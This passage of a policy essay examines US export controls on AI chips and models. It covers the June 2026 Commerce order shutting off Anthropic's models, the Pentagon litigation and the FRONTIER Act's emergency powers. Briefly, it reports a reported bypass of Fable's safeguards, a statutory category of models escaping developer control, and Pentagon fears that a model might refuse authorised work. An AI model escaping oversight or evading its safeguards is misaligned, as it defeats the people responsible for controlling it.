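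The letters are a sensible way for BIS to act when it learns that a shipment is bound for a weapons laboratory, since it should not have to spend months amending its regulations first. But Nvidia's case was different. After BIS tightened its published limits in 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20, to stay within them. On April 9, 2025, the government informed Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well, and five days later that the requirement would last for the indefinite future. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion that quarter, mostly on stock it could no longer sell.

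Whether or not the H20 should have been sold in China, Nvidia had designed it to satisfy the rules, and BIS still imposed a licence requirement by letter. On Lovett's definition this is close to arbitrary power, because BIS could bypass the rules by letter when it preferred to. The letter also had no expiry date. ECRA requires advance notice to two congressional committees of any amendment to the export regulations, but this duty does not seem to cover a letter to one company, which does not amend them. In June 2026 the government also used a letter to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic's models.

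### From the Diffusion Rule to November 2026

The published rules have not been much steadier. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended chip licensing to most of the world, with exceptions for 18 close allies and limits on how much computing power most other countries could buy. It also put controls on the weights of some advanced closed models, meaning the numbers that a model learns in training (BIS, 2025). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) noted that the rule took effect at once, though companies had until May 15 to comply. Public comments were also due by May 15, so companies had to comply as soon as the comment period ended.

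Before that day, on May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, publish a formal notice later and issue a replacement at some point, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

Republicans can hardly object to a policy change that follows from a new president's election, but the way BIS made this one is a problem. A year later, the rule was still subject to what BIS (2026), in guidance dated May 31, 2026, called its "non-enforcement policy". The guidance warned exporters that an older requirement, for chips going to companies headquartered in China wherever the chips ended up, had never lapsed. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023. Exporters thus had to work out which parts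 of the regulations BIS intended to enforce. For the rest, they relied on its forbearance, as the American colonists relied on Parliament's after the repeal of the Stamp Act.

In the summer of 2025 the government began to charge for permission to export chips. Nvidia said in July that officials had assured it of licences for the H20, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25 per cent share.

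These deals are hard to reconcile with the law. ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with" the consideration of a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A defender could say that the companies volunteered the money and that it paid for nothing in the licensing process. On the republican view, however, consent does not make power less arbitrary, and these companies agreed to terms set by the only body that could let them sell. It is also unclear what the payment was for. Taking 15 per cent of the revenue did not reduce any risk the H20 posed to national security, and if the chip posed none, Nvidia should not have needed to pay. Nobody had much reason to sue, since the companies with the best claim wanted the licences.

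The next step was a published rule. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. The conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, third-party testing there, and checks on customers and remote users. The government collected its 25 per cent separately, through a tariff on such chips when they entered the United States on their way to China. Any exporter could now read the criteria, which was an improvement on a bargain struck in the White House, but case-by-case review still leaves BIS free to refuse a licence.

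Another rule lasted about six weeks. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to affiliates that they owned, then suspended the change in November as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026, whereas ECRA, which gives BIS the power to impose such rules, has no sunset clause.

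Then in mid-November 2026 BIS issued a 132-page interim final rule, a rule that takes effect before the public can comment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its two main parts. One requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The other requires a licence for chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on November 19, three days after it went on public display. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

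It is unclear who made this rule. BIS's announcement describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ECRA does not name the Treasury among the agencies that run export controls, though the words "as appropriate" allow for its involvement. Anyone who wanted to hold an official to account for the rule would first have to find out who was responsible.

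Some of these changes were probably unavoidable. Chips improve every year, smugglers find new routes, and a government that gave six months' notice of a ban would cause a rush of orders. These are good reasons to act first and hear objections soon afterwards, but they do not explain why a rule should stay on the books unenforced for a year, or why a licence should cost a share of the revenue.

### What Congress could change

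ECRA requires the Commerce Secretary to report to Congress by the end of each year on licence processing times, enforcement and the effects of the controls. Congress can therefore learn a good deal, but mostly after decisions have been made, and some members want a say beforehand. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced in the House in December 2025, would have treated exports of advanced chips like major arms sales. The Commerce Department would have had to notify Congress before licensing an export to China or another adversary, and Congress would have had 30 days to block it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

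Senator Jim Banks then got a version of the Act into the Senate's annual defence bill, as WBIW reported in July in *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the final defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. As of December 4, Congress had not yet voted on the package.

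A ban of this kind does fairly well on the seven conditions. It is general and public, elected representatives wrote it, and no official can waive it for a share of the revenue. Reviewing licences one by one is less attractive because it draws politicians into deciding individual cases. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never used it to stop a sale. The president can veto a resolution that blocks a sale, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

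Neither measure would do much for a company that thinks BIS has treated it unfairly. Congress could help such a company by repealing the subsection of ECRA that removes judicial review, perhaps with special procedures for secret evidence. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, an early and influential case for governing AI through chips, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) warned that compute controls could invade privacy and concentrate power. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone, revisiting the controls regularly and attaching both substantive and procedural safeguards to all of them. The American regime mostly follows the first recommendation, since its limits target data-centre chips. It has revisited its controls constantly, though not in the orderly way they had in mind, and its procedural safeguards have weakened since the paper appeared.

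### People without a vote

If Congress required BIS to publish stable rules, stop governing by letter and defend its refusals before a judge, an American chipmaker would have little left to complain about. But the regime exists to restrict foreigners, and a data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur would still need permission from officials who answer to American voters, not Malaysian ones.

Pettit (2016) describes this predicament in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, though he does not discuss chips. He argues that a people can control its own state completely and still be unfree, because a stronger state, a corporation or an international agency can interfere with what that state does. He thinks domination of a state matters only because citizens cannot control a government that somebody else controls. On his account, even a benevolent colonial government dominates the people under it. It would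 not help them if the colonial power were a model democracy at home, because its government would answer to its own voters, as the Parliament that taxed the American colonists did.

US export controls interfere with private companies because the government is restricting sales of chips it does not own. It stops private sellers from dealing with willing buyers, and ECRA covers "reexports" and "in-country transfers" as well as exports. A company in Singapore that wants to sell its own servers to another company in Singapore may first need a US licence. By Pettit's definition, this removes an option that both companies would otherwise have.

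A better objection is that no country has a right to whatever chips it likes. Pettit thinks a people's "sovereign liberties" include only choices that every people could enjoy at once, just as a person's basic liberties stop where they would harm others. He excludes contributing to global harms such as climate change and drug-resistant bacteria. Helping someone build a model that can design a pathogen would presumably be excluded too. But Pettit expects the limits of these liberties to be settled through long debate and compromise within an international order, and here one country has set them alone.

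The five countries in the November rule also have some reason to doubt that they are merely unlucky. A Brazilian company that wants chips in Brazil needs a licence, while an American company operating there may not. BIS can answer that chips held by American companies are less likely to reach China, which may well be true, but Brazil cannot test that answer before anyone other than the Americans.

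Under Pettit's "straight-talk test" for relations between countries, peoples are free in their dealings with one another if their representatives can speak plainly, without the tone of a supplicant or a master. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore was reviewing the new rule. A small country can do little more in public. Bargaining has worked better for the United Arab Emirates. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the country had secured licences for Nvidia chips after agreeing to match them with investment in the United States.

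Not every outside constraint is domination. *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2002) gives the example of Tasmania, which kept laws against homosexuals into the 1990s with apparent majority support. Australia had signed a United Nations convention prohibiting such discrimination, and the federal government used it to overrule the Tasmanian parliament. Pettit sees this as a gain for democracy, since it gave a minority a way to challenge laws it could not defeat at the polls. Unlike Australia, which had accepted the convention, Malaysia never accepted ECRA.

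*Legitimate International Institutions* (Pettit 2010) starts from the premise that an international agency can dominate states just as a state can dominate individuals. Nobody elects the officials of such agencies, and Pettit does not think anybody needs to. In the 2002 paper, he asks that people be able to contest an agency's decisions. This requires that all sides recognise a common set of considerations as relevant, that the agency work in the open, and that whoever judges the challenges have the confidence of all sides. National governments can then press their citizens' complaints, as can campaigning organisations. He thinks any international institution could meet these requirements, so long as no single country or group of countries dominates it.

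BIS fails Pettit's test at the outset because it is an agency of one country. Domestic reform could still narrow the gap. Congress could require BIS to invite comments from foreign companies and governments, give them hearings, and let them sue on the same terms as Americans. These protections would be worth having, and foreigners now have fewer of them than Americans do. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution, so many of them cannot use one of the two routes into court that ECRA leaves open. But even after reform, American judges would still be applying a statute about American security, and only Congress could rewrite it. No amount of domestic accountability can satisfy Pettit's account, because the other countries would still lack control. The seven conditions miss this problem because they require an authority to answer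 to elected bodies without specifying which country's.

Existing international arrangements do not fill this gap. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on lists of sensitive goods, but each makes its own licensing decisions. None of the five countries in the November rule is a member.

Miotti and Wasil proposed a treaty in 2023 to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, proposed a cap under a coalition led by the United States and China. A cap would restrict people far more than chip licensing does, but it could be easier to justify to them if their governments had a real choice about joining and could help to run it. Pettit points out that leaving an international body can become so damaging that no member could seriously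 consider it. He also requires that no group of countries dominate the body, which would be hard to ensure in a coalition with two leaders. If the United States and China set the cap and enforced it on everyone else, it would fail the republican test, even if they were right about the danger.

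## The June 2026 order against Anthropic: a licence requirement imposed by letter

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an is-informed letter, the kind of private notice it had been sending to chip companies, to stop two AI models that were already in use. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI.

### From June 2 to July 1

The executive order of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up the voluntary early-access arrangement that Stanger criticised. It states that nothing in the part creating this arrangement authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But a later clause leaves every agency's existing powers untouched, and another gives no one the right to enforce the order against the government, so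 the disclaimer offered developers little protection.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It concerned Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards meant to block hacking. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, the letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

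The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. The company could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so that night it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes a second letter, which Lutnick sent on June 26. He cited "significant progress" and lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30, after 18 days, he withdrew the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1, according to Chatham House's *The US government's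 latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### Why lawyers called it novel

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation allows BIS to require a licence when a product might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

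The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or treated using a model over the internet as an export. BIS had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code, and companies had relied on that ever since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had the power.

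Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might argue that access is an export. Fable's users receive replies and never see the model's weights, but a rival laboratory could collect enough replies to train its own model. Anthropic has itself complained of this practice, called distillation. The essay finds the argument weak because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a runnable program as an export of its source code, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program.

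The ban also did not match the regulation. Mayer Brown thought the worry about foreign military intelligence had some basis in what was publicly known about the models, but knew of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, took a more favourable view of the government's legal position. He found its authority plausible on its face but still called the order "standardless". The two judgments are compatible because a statute can give an official a power without setting a standard for its use. For a republican, that would be a reason to worry about the statute.

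### "Tools at our disposal"

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, confirmed to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required (S&P Global 2026). BIS needs formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments to decide a licence application, but not to send an is-informed letter. Those departments would therefore have had more say over a shipment of chips than over this order, which shut off two models worldwide.

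Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. He said the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", and that another part of the Commerce Department handles such assessments.

Representative Ami Bera then asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward if it did not volunteer. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting the spread of models, and that any company tempted to stray from the path in the June 2 order was now aware of them. The president's order disclaims mandatory licensing, but a company that declines to volunteer its model now knows that BIS may impose a licence requirement by letter. That threat works even if BIS never sends another letter, and it plainly fails the last of the seven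 conditions, that there be no way round the rules.

### The case for the order

Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way past Fable's safeguards. He thought the flaw was serious enough that the model could be used as a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused.

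If that is right, the order is easier to defend than its paperwork. A model that huge numbers of people could already use might have done a lot of damage while BIS drafted a rule and collected comments. Officials also met the company within three days, restored some access after two weeks and then lifted the restriction altogether. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the episode might be best understood as a contested safety measure carried out with the wrong instrument. The order probably targeted foreigners only because export control was the one legal tool available.

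Anthropic disputes most of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the weakness as narrow, and the flaws it had exposed in other software as minor, already known and discoverable by rival models. Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The civil liberties group EFF objected that models with similar abilities faced no export controls, and suggested that the order might be another attempt to punish the company.

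The suspicion is understandable, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic a few months earlier and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. But on June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new models only to a small group of partners. So Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, although a request to one company and a ban on another are not a general rule. Outsiders cannot tell who was right about the danger, because neither side has published enough evidence.

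### Two disputes in court

The lawsuit over the June order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. Legion sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers, one of the few claims that ECRA leaves open. It dropped the case when access returned. Its lawyer, in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so BIS can still make the same legal argument next time.

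The courts had longer to review the Pentagon's action. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. A formal designation followed on March 3. It was based on two statutes, and challenges under each go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington.

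In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in late March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it due process and acted arbitrarily and capriciously. The due process finding shows how a hearing can correct a mistake before the government acts on it. The Pentagon's four-page justification rested mainly on the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter its models in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic had no access that would let it do so once a model was in place, and the government did not dispute this in court. Lin concluded that the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the government had asked it beforehand.

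The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, declining in April to suspend the designation while the case went on. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

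The judges disagreed about whether the statute requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority looked only at what the company might do, while the dissenting judge thought Congress had meant to stop deliberate, deceptive sabotage. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic, warns that a contractor could now be treated as a security risk for openly insisting on its contract terms. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would grant the request.

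This litigation shows both the value and the limits of judicial review. Lin could examine the Pentagon's reasons and found them inadequate, whereas ECRA would have kept her from applying the "arbitrary and capricious" standard to Lutnick's letter. But even her first, provisional ruling came more than two weeks after Anthropic sued, and the June ban lasted only 18 days. The Washington court took more than six months to reach judgment. A company whose product may be obsolete within a year needs courts that can rule faster and have more power to review the government's reasons.

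### Rules, reasons and a hearing

On June 11 Anthropic could not have learned from any published export rule that Fable 5 needed a licence, and it could not have learned much more on July 1. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the parties settled the matter through private letters, so other developers still do not know what triggered the ban or what satisfied the government. Fortune (2026) reports Lutnick's public explanation that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a standard no engineer could test a model against.

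Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask for the missing reasons. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what standards and evidence the department had used, whether it had tested other models in the same way, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency review process that ECRA requires for identifying emerging technologies.

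It is less clear whether Anthropic got a hearing. The company put its case to officials repeatedly, and they changed their minds. But it was arguing before the department that had imposed the ban and could keep it in place indefinitely. Lutnick wrote in his letter of June 26 that the company had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". Axios notes that he did not elaborate. This looks more like bargaining than a hearing, and a company bargaining for its main product has a strong reason to be agreeable. Customers such as Legion had no part in the talks.

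The order also does badly on Pettit's tough-luck test. A company already fighting the government in court could hardly avoid suspecting hostility when it received an unexplained ban on a Friday evening. The government may not have been hostile, in which case published criteria and an outside reviewer would have helped it too, by letting it prove its good faith.

### Could the order have been right and still arbitrary?

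Lutnick's power was arbitrary in the republican sense even if Sacks was correct about everything. In that case, nearly everyone, including the foreigners the order shut out, had an interest in stopping Fable 5, and Lutnick served that interest. But no effective rules bound him, the people affected did not control him, and nothing forced him to serve their interests. He was in the same position as the imaginary agency of brilliant scientists.

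An emergency could partly excuse the lack of general rules, because an authority facing a new danger may have to act before it has written any criteria. It is a much weaker excuse for failing to meet the other conditions. Lutnick could have added a paragraph of reasons, a date on which the order would lapse, and the name of somebody outside his department who would hear the company the following week, all without delaying the order by more than an hour or two. Lin made a similar distinction in the Pentagon case, where she accepted that real urgency can justify hearing a company after acting against it but required the government to show that the urgency was real.

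The quick withdrawal matters, because eighteen days of interference are better than a year and because it suggests that keeping the ban was damaging for the government. Rozenshtein observed at the time that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. On Pettit's account, an official who suffers consequences for using a power holds less of it. But here the consequences depended on the target. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion, and a small laboratory that received the same letter could not count on daily talks with the government.

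Lutnick withdrew the ban but kept the power to impose one. Kessler's remark about the tools at his disposal has much the same effect as Parliament's declaration, when it repealed the Stamp Act, that it could still make laws binding the colonies. The withdrawal also removed Legion's reason to sue, so a judge lost the chance to decide whether the order had been lawful.

In its statement of June 12, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute set out a clear, fair and open procedure based on technical facts. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, since it wanted its models back and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A large developer can also bear the cost of a formal process more easily than a newcomer can. But days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous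 models, with protections against political favouritism, so the company did not adopt the position in response to the order. Rozenshtein, who was not selling a model, also wanted Congress to write the standards and the procedure into law, as the FRONTIER Act would for emergency orders.

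## The FRONTIER Act: emergency orders with deadlines, hearings and review

On July 23, 2026, about three weeks after Fable 5 returned, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the commerce secretary stop a frontier model in an emergency. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, sets deadlines for the secretary, gives the developer a hearing and makes every order lapse after a fixed time. It would have fixed many of the faults in the June letter to Anthropic. But a shutdown as short as the one that followed the letter could still begin and end before any ordinary court could review it.

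The sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took the bill from a much longer discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts seven weeks from draft to bill, which is fast for Congress. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought the override made it worse than nothing as written. The FRONTIER Act overrides state requirements on only three subjects (disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports), but without a time limit.

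Most of the bill is about transparency. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, undergo audits and report dangerous incidents, but they would not need the government's permission to release a model. Section 8 is the part that matters to a republican, because it would let an official order developers to stop.

### What counts as an emergency

The secretary may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

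- It gives someone help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Officials can raise that figure by regulation, after public comment, but only Congress can lower it.

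These are the general published rules that were missing in June. But they are looser than they look, because "imminent" means that the risk is "present or impending", and a risk can be present long before any harm is near. A model that could help someone make a pathogen poses that risk from the day of its release, even if nobody manages to make one for years. A secretary who read the definition this way could treat every model with such abilities as an emergency.

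The secretary also chooses whom to act against. If three companies offer models with the same dangerous ability, the bill lets the secretary issue an order against only one of them. EFF made much the same complaint in June. Anthropic argued at the time that rival models could find the same software flaws, but that defence might not help it much under the bill, because the definition excludes information available in a similar form elsewhere only if the source is "other than a foundation model".

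If the secretary has published methods for assessing these risks, a final order must also come with a technical assessment that applies them, which is a further check on the secretary's judgement. But section 8 does not require the secretary to publish any methods, so the secretary can avoid this check by publishing none.

### From provisional order to final order

The secretary begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing the order, the secretary must warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. The secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent, but must then explain why in writing. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It must state its preliminary basis, the source of the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any available fix.

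The developer has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The developer may see all the information the secretary relied on, and the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. After that decision, or after the ten days if the developer makes no request, the secretary may issue a final order with a full written finding. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on the facts at the time of renewal.

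The timetable below uses the longest periods the bill allows and starts on June 12, 2026, the date of the letter to Anthropic.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | June 12 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | June 15 | Last day to send the order and its basis to four committees of Congress |
| 10 | June 22 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
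| 40 | July 22 | Last day to decide a hearing requested on day 10 |
| 45 | July 27 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 55 | August 6 | Last day for a court to set a timetable, if the developer sues over a final order on day 45 |
| 135 | October 25 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it |
| 225 | January 23, 2027 | The first renewal lapses |

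A developer can shorten this by requesting a hearing early. If it does so on day 1, the secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order lapses within a week after the decision.

The Act also keeps the secretary from benefiting from delay. If a developer requests a hearing, the secretary cannot issue a final order until the hearing is decided, so without a decision the provisional order expires on day 45. The secretary cannot then issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. In export licensing, by contrast, delay hurts the applicant, because a chipmaker whose application is stuck in the backlog has no licence and no refusal to appeal.

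The secretary must lift any order, provisional or final, once the developer meets its stated conditions or the risk has passed. A developer can ask for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days, but section 8 sets no penalty for a late answer.

### Forty-five days without ordinary review

No court may review, suspend or stay a provisional order before the secretary issues a final one. Once there is a final order, the developer can challenge both orders in the federal district court in Washington and appeal its decision. That court can set a final order aside if it is arbitrary and capricious, a standard that ECRA excludes from export cases. If the secretary never issues a final order, the developer cannot challenge the provisional order this way.

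Suppose Anthropic had received a provisional order instead of a letter on June 12, and had asked the next morning for a hearing and for the order to be lifted. The secretary would have had until June 27 to answer the request to lift the order and until July 13 to decide the request for a hearing. If the secretary had lifted the order on June 30, as Lutnick did, the shutdown would still have lasted 18 days, and no court could have reviewed whether there was an emergency. An order that ran until July 27 could also have ended without that review.

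The bill makes a narrow exception for constitutional claims. A developer may argue at any time that section 8, or the structure or authority of the secretary under the Act, violates the Constitution. Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon partly because officials had used their powers to punish Anthropic for its criticism. A developer with the same complaint about a provisional order might fall outside the exception and have to wait for a final order that never comes. It could point out that the Supreme Court is reluctant to read statutes as barring constitutional claims, but this bill states the bar fairly clearly.

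There is good reason to keep judges out at first, because a judge with one day to read the evidence might release a model that then helped somebody attack a power grid, which no later ruling could undo. But this seems to justify a delay of a week or two, not 45 days. Congress could also let a court hear the case early while leaving the order in force until it ruled. A stricter approach would require the government to get a court's approval in advance, whereas section 8 delays court review until the most urgent period is over.

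Few developers would risk disobeying an order to get the question before a judge. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who violates an order wilfully faces up to ten years in prison. If the government sues a developer for breaking a final order, the developer cannot argue in its defence that the order was invalid.

### What the bill would have added in June

Under section 8, Anthropic would have received a written basis for the order and a list of conditions for lifting it, both of which Lutnick's letter left out. At a hearing, it could also have demanded the information on which the secretary relied. The order would have lapsed by July 27 unless the secretary made a full finding, so the secretary could not have issued it "until further notice."

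The bill would also have kept Congress better informed, and four of its members would not have had to write to ask for information. It would have required Lutnick to send the order and its basis to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and both houses' judiciary committees within three days, and to report on his use of the power every six months. The committees could not have overturned the order by themselves, but they could have questioned him while it was still in force.

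Other developers would have learned something about why the order ended, because the secretary must publish any decision to lift an order, with reasons, but may redact trade secrets and security details. The bill is weaker on provisional orders that lapse, because the secretary never has to publish them, though nothing in section 8 stops the developer from publishing them.

Section 8 would also have let the secretary write a narrower order, with restrictions that apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. Anthropic might then have restored access by fixing the flaw that David Sacks described. But the section also allows restrictions on "categories of persons", which could include foreigners, so the secretary could still impose a nationality ban that a company can obey only by shutting off everyone.

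### The secretary as judge

The secretary conducts the hearing or picks the officer who does. Either way, the secretary, who issued the order, also decides whether there was enough evidence for it. The secretary bears the burden of proof, but this is a weaker safeguard than usual because the secretary also judges whether the burden has been met.

Such a hearing can still correct honest mistakes, like the Pentagon's belief that Anthropic could disable its models in the middle of an operation. The evidence the developer obtains will also help it challenge any final order in court. But these benefits depend on the secretary's willingness to listen, or on the case lasting long enough to reach a judge. A republican would want a hearing officer from outside the Commerce Department whom the secretary could not choose or dismiss. This need not slow the government down, since the order would stay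 in force during the hearing.

Only the developer may request a hearing or ask the secretary to lift an order. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June, would have had no right to do either, nor would a hospital whose software ran on the suspended model. The order also binds anyone who knows of it and takes part in the forbidden activity with the developer. This could include a company that hosts the model on its servers, which would face the same fines but could not request a hearing.

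People who fear the model have no role in the procedure either. If the secretary lifts an order after a private meeting with the developer, these people can read the published reasons but cannot object at a hearing. The only outsiders with a formal part in starting the process are the licensed auditors that the largest developers must hire. Auditors who conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. The republican demand that everyone be able to contest decisions does not require a full hearing for every customer. The secretary could accept written objections from the public, or the bill could admit people with a direct stake in the outcome, as American nuclear licensing does. The bill does not limit court challenges to developers, so some customers may be able to challenge a final order, but by then they could have been without the model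 for 45 days.

### Renewals and the missing sunset clause

The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. Four 90-day periods cover almost a year, after which a model may well be obsolete, so a series of temporary orders could have the effect of a permanent ban.

The secretary must make a new finding for each renewal, send it to Congress and publish it. Each renewal can also be challenged in court. An order therefore cannot stay in force through neglect, as the unenforced Diffusion Rule stayed on the books. But the same official makes every finding. The developer gets no new hearing at renewal, because the right to one applies only to provisional orders, and the secretary may summarily reject repeated requests to lift the order if they rest on nothing new. Congress could require someone else's approval after, for example, the second renewal. By then the government would have had more than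 seven months to collect evidence and could no longer cite urgency.

The power itself never expires, since Section 8 has no sunset clause and Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions none elsewhere in the bill. This is a fault under the usual republican argument for expiry. The bill's figures will also become outdated, and a later Congress may find that the threshold of 10^26 operations covers too many models or too few.

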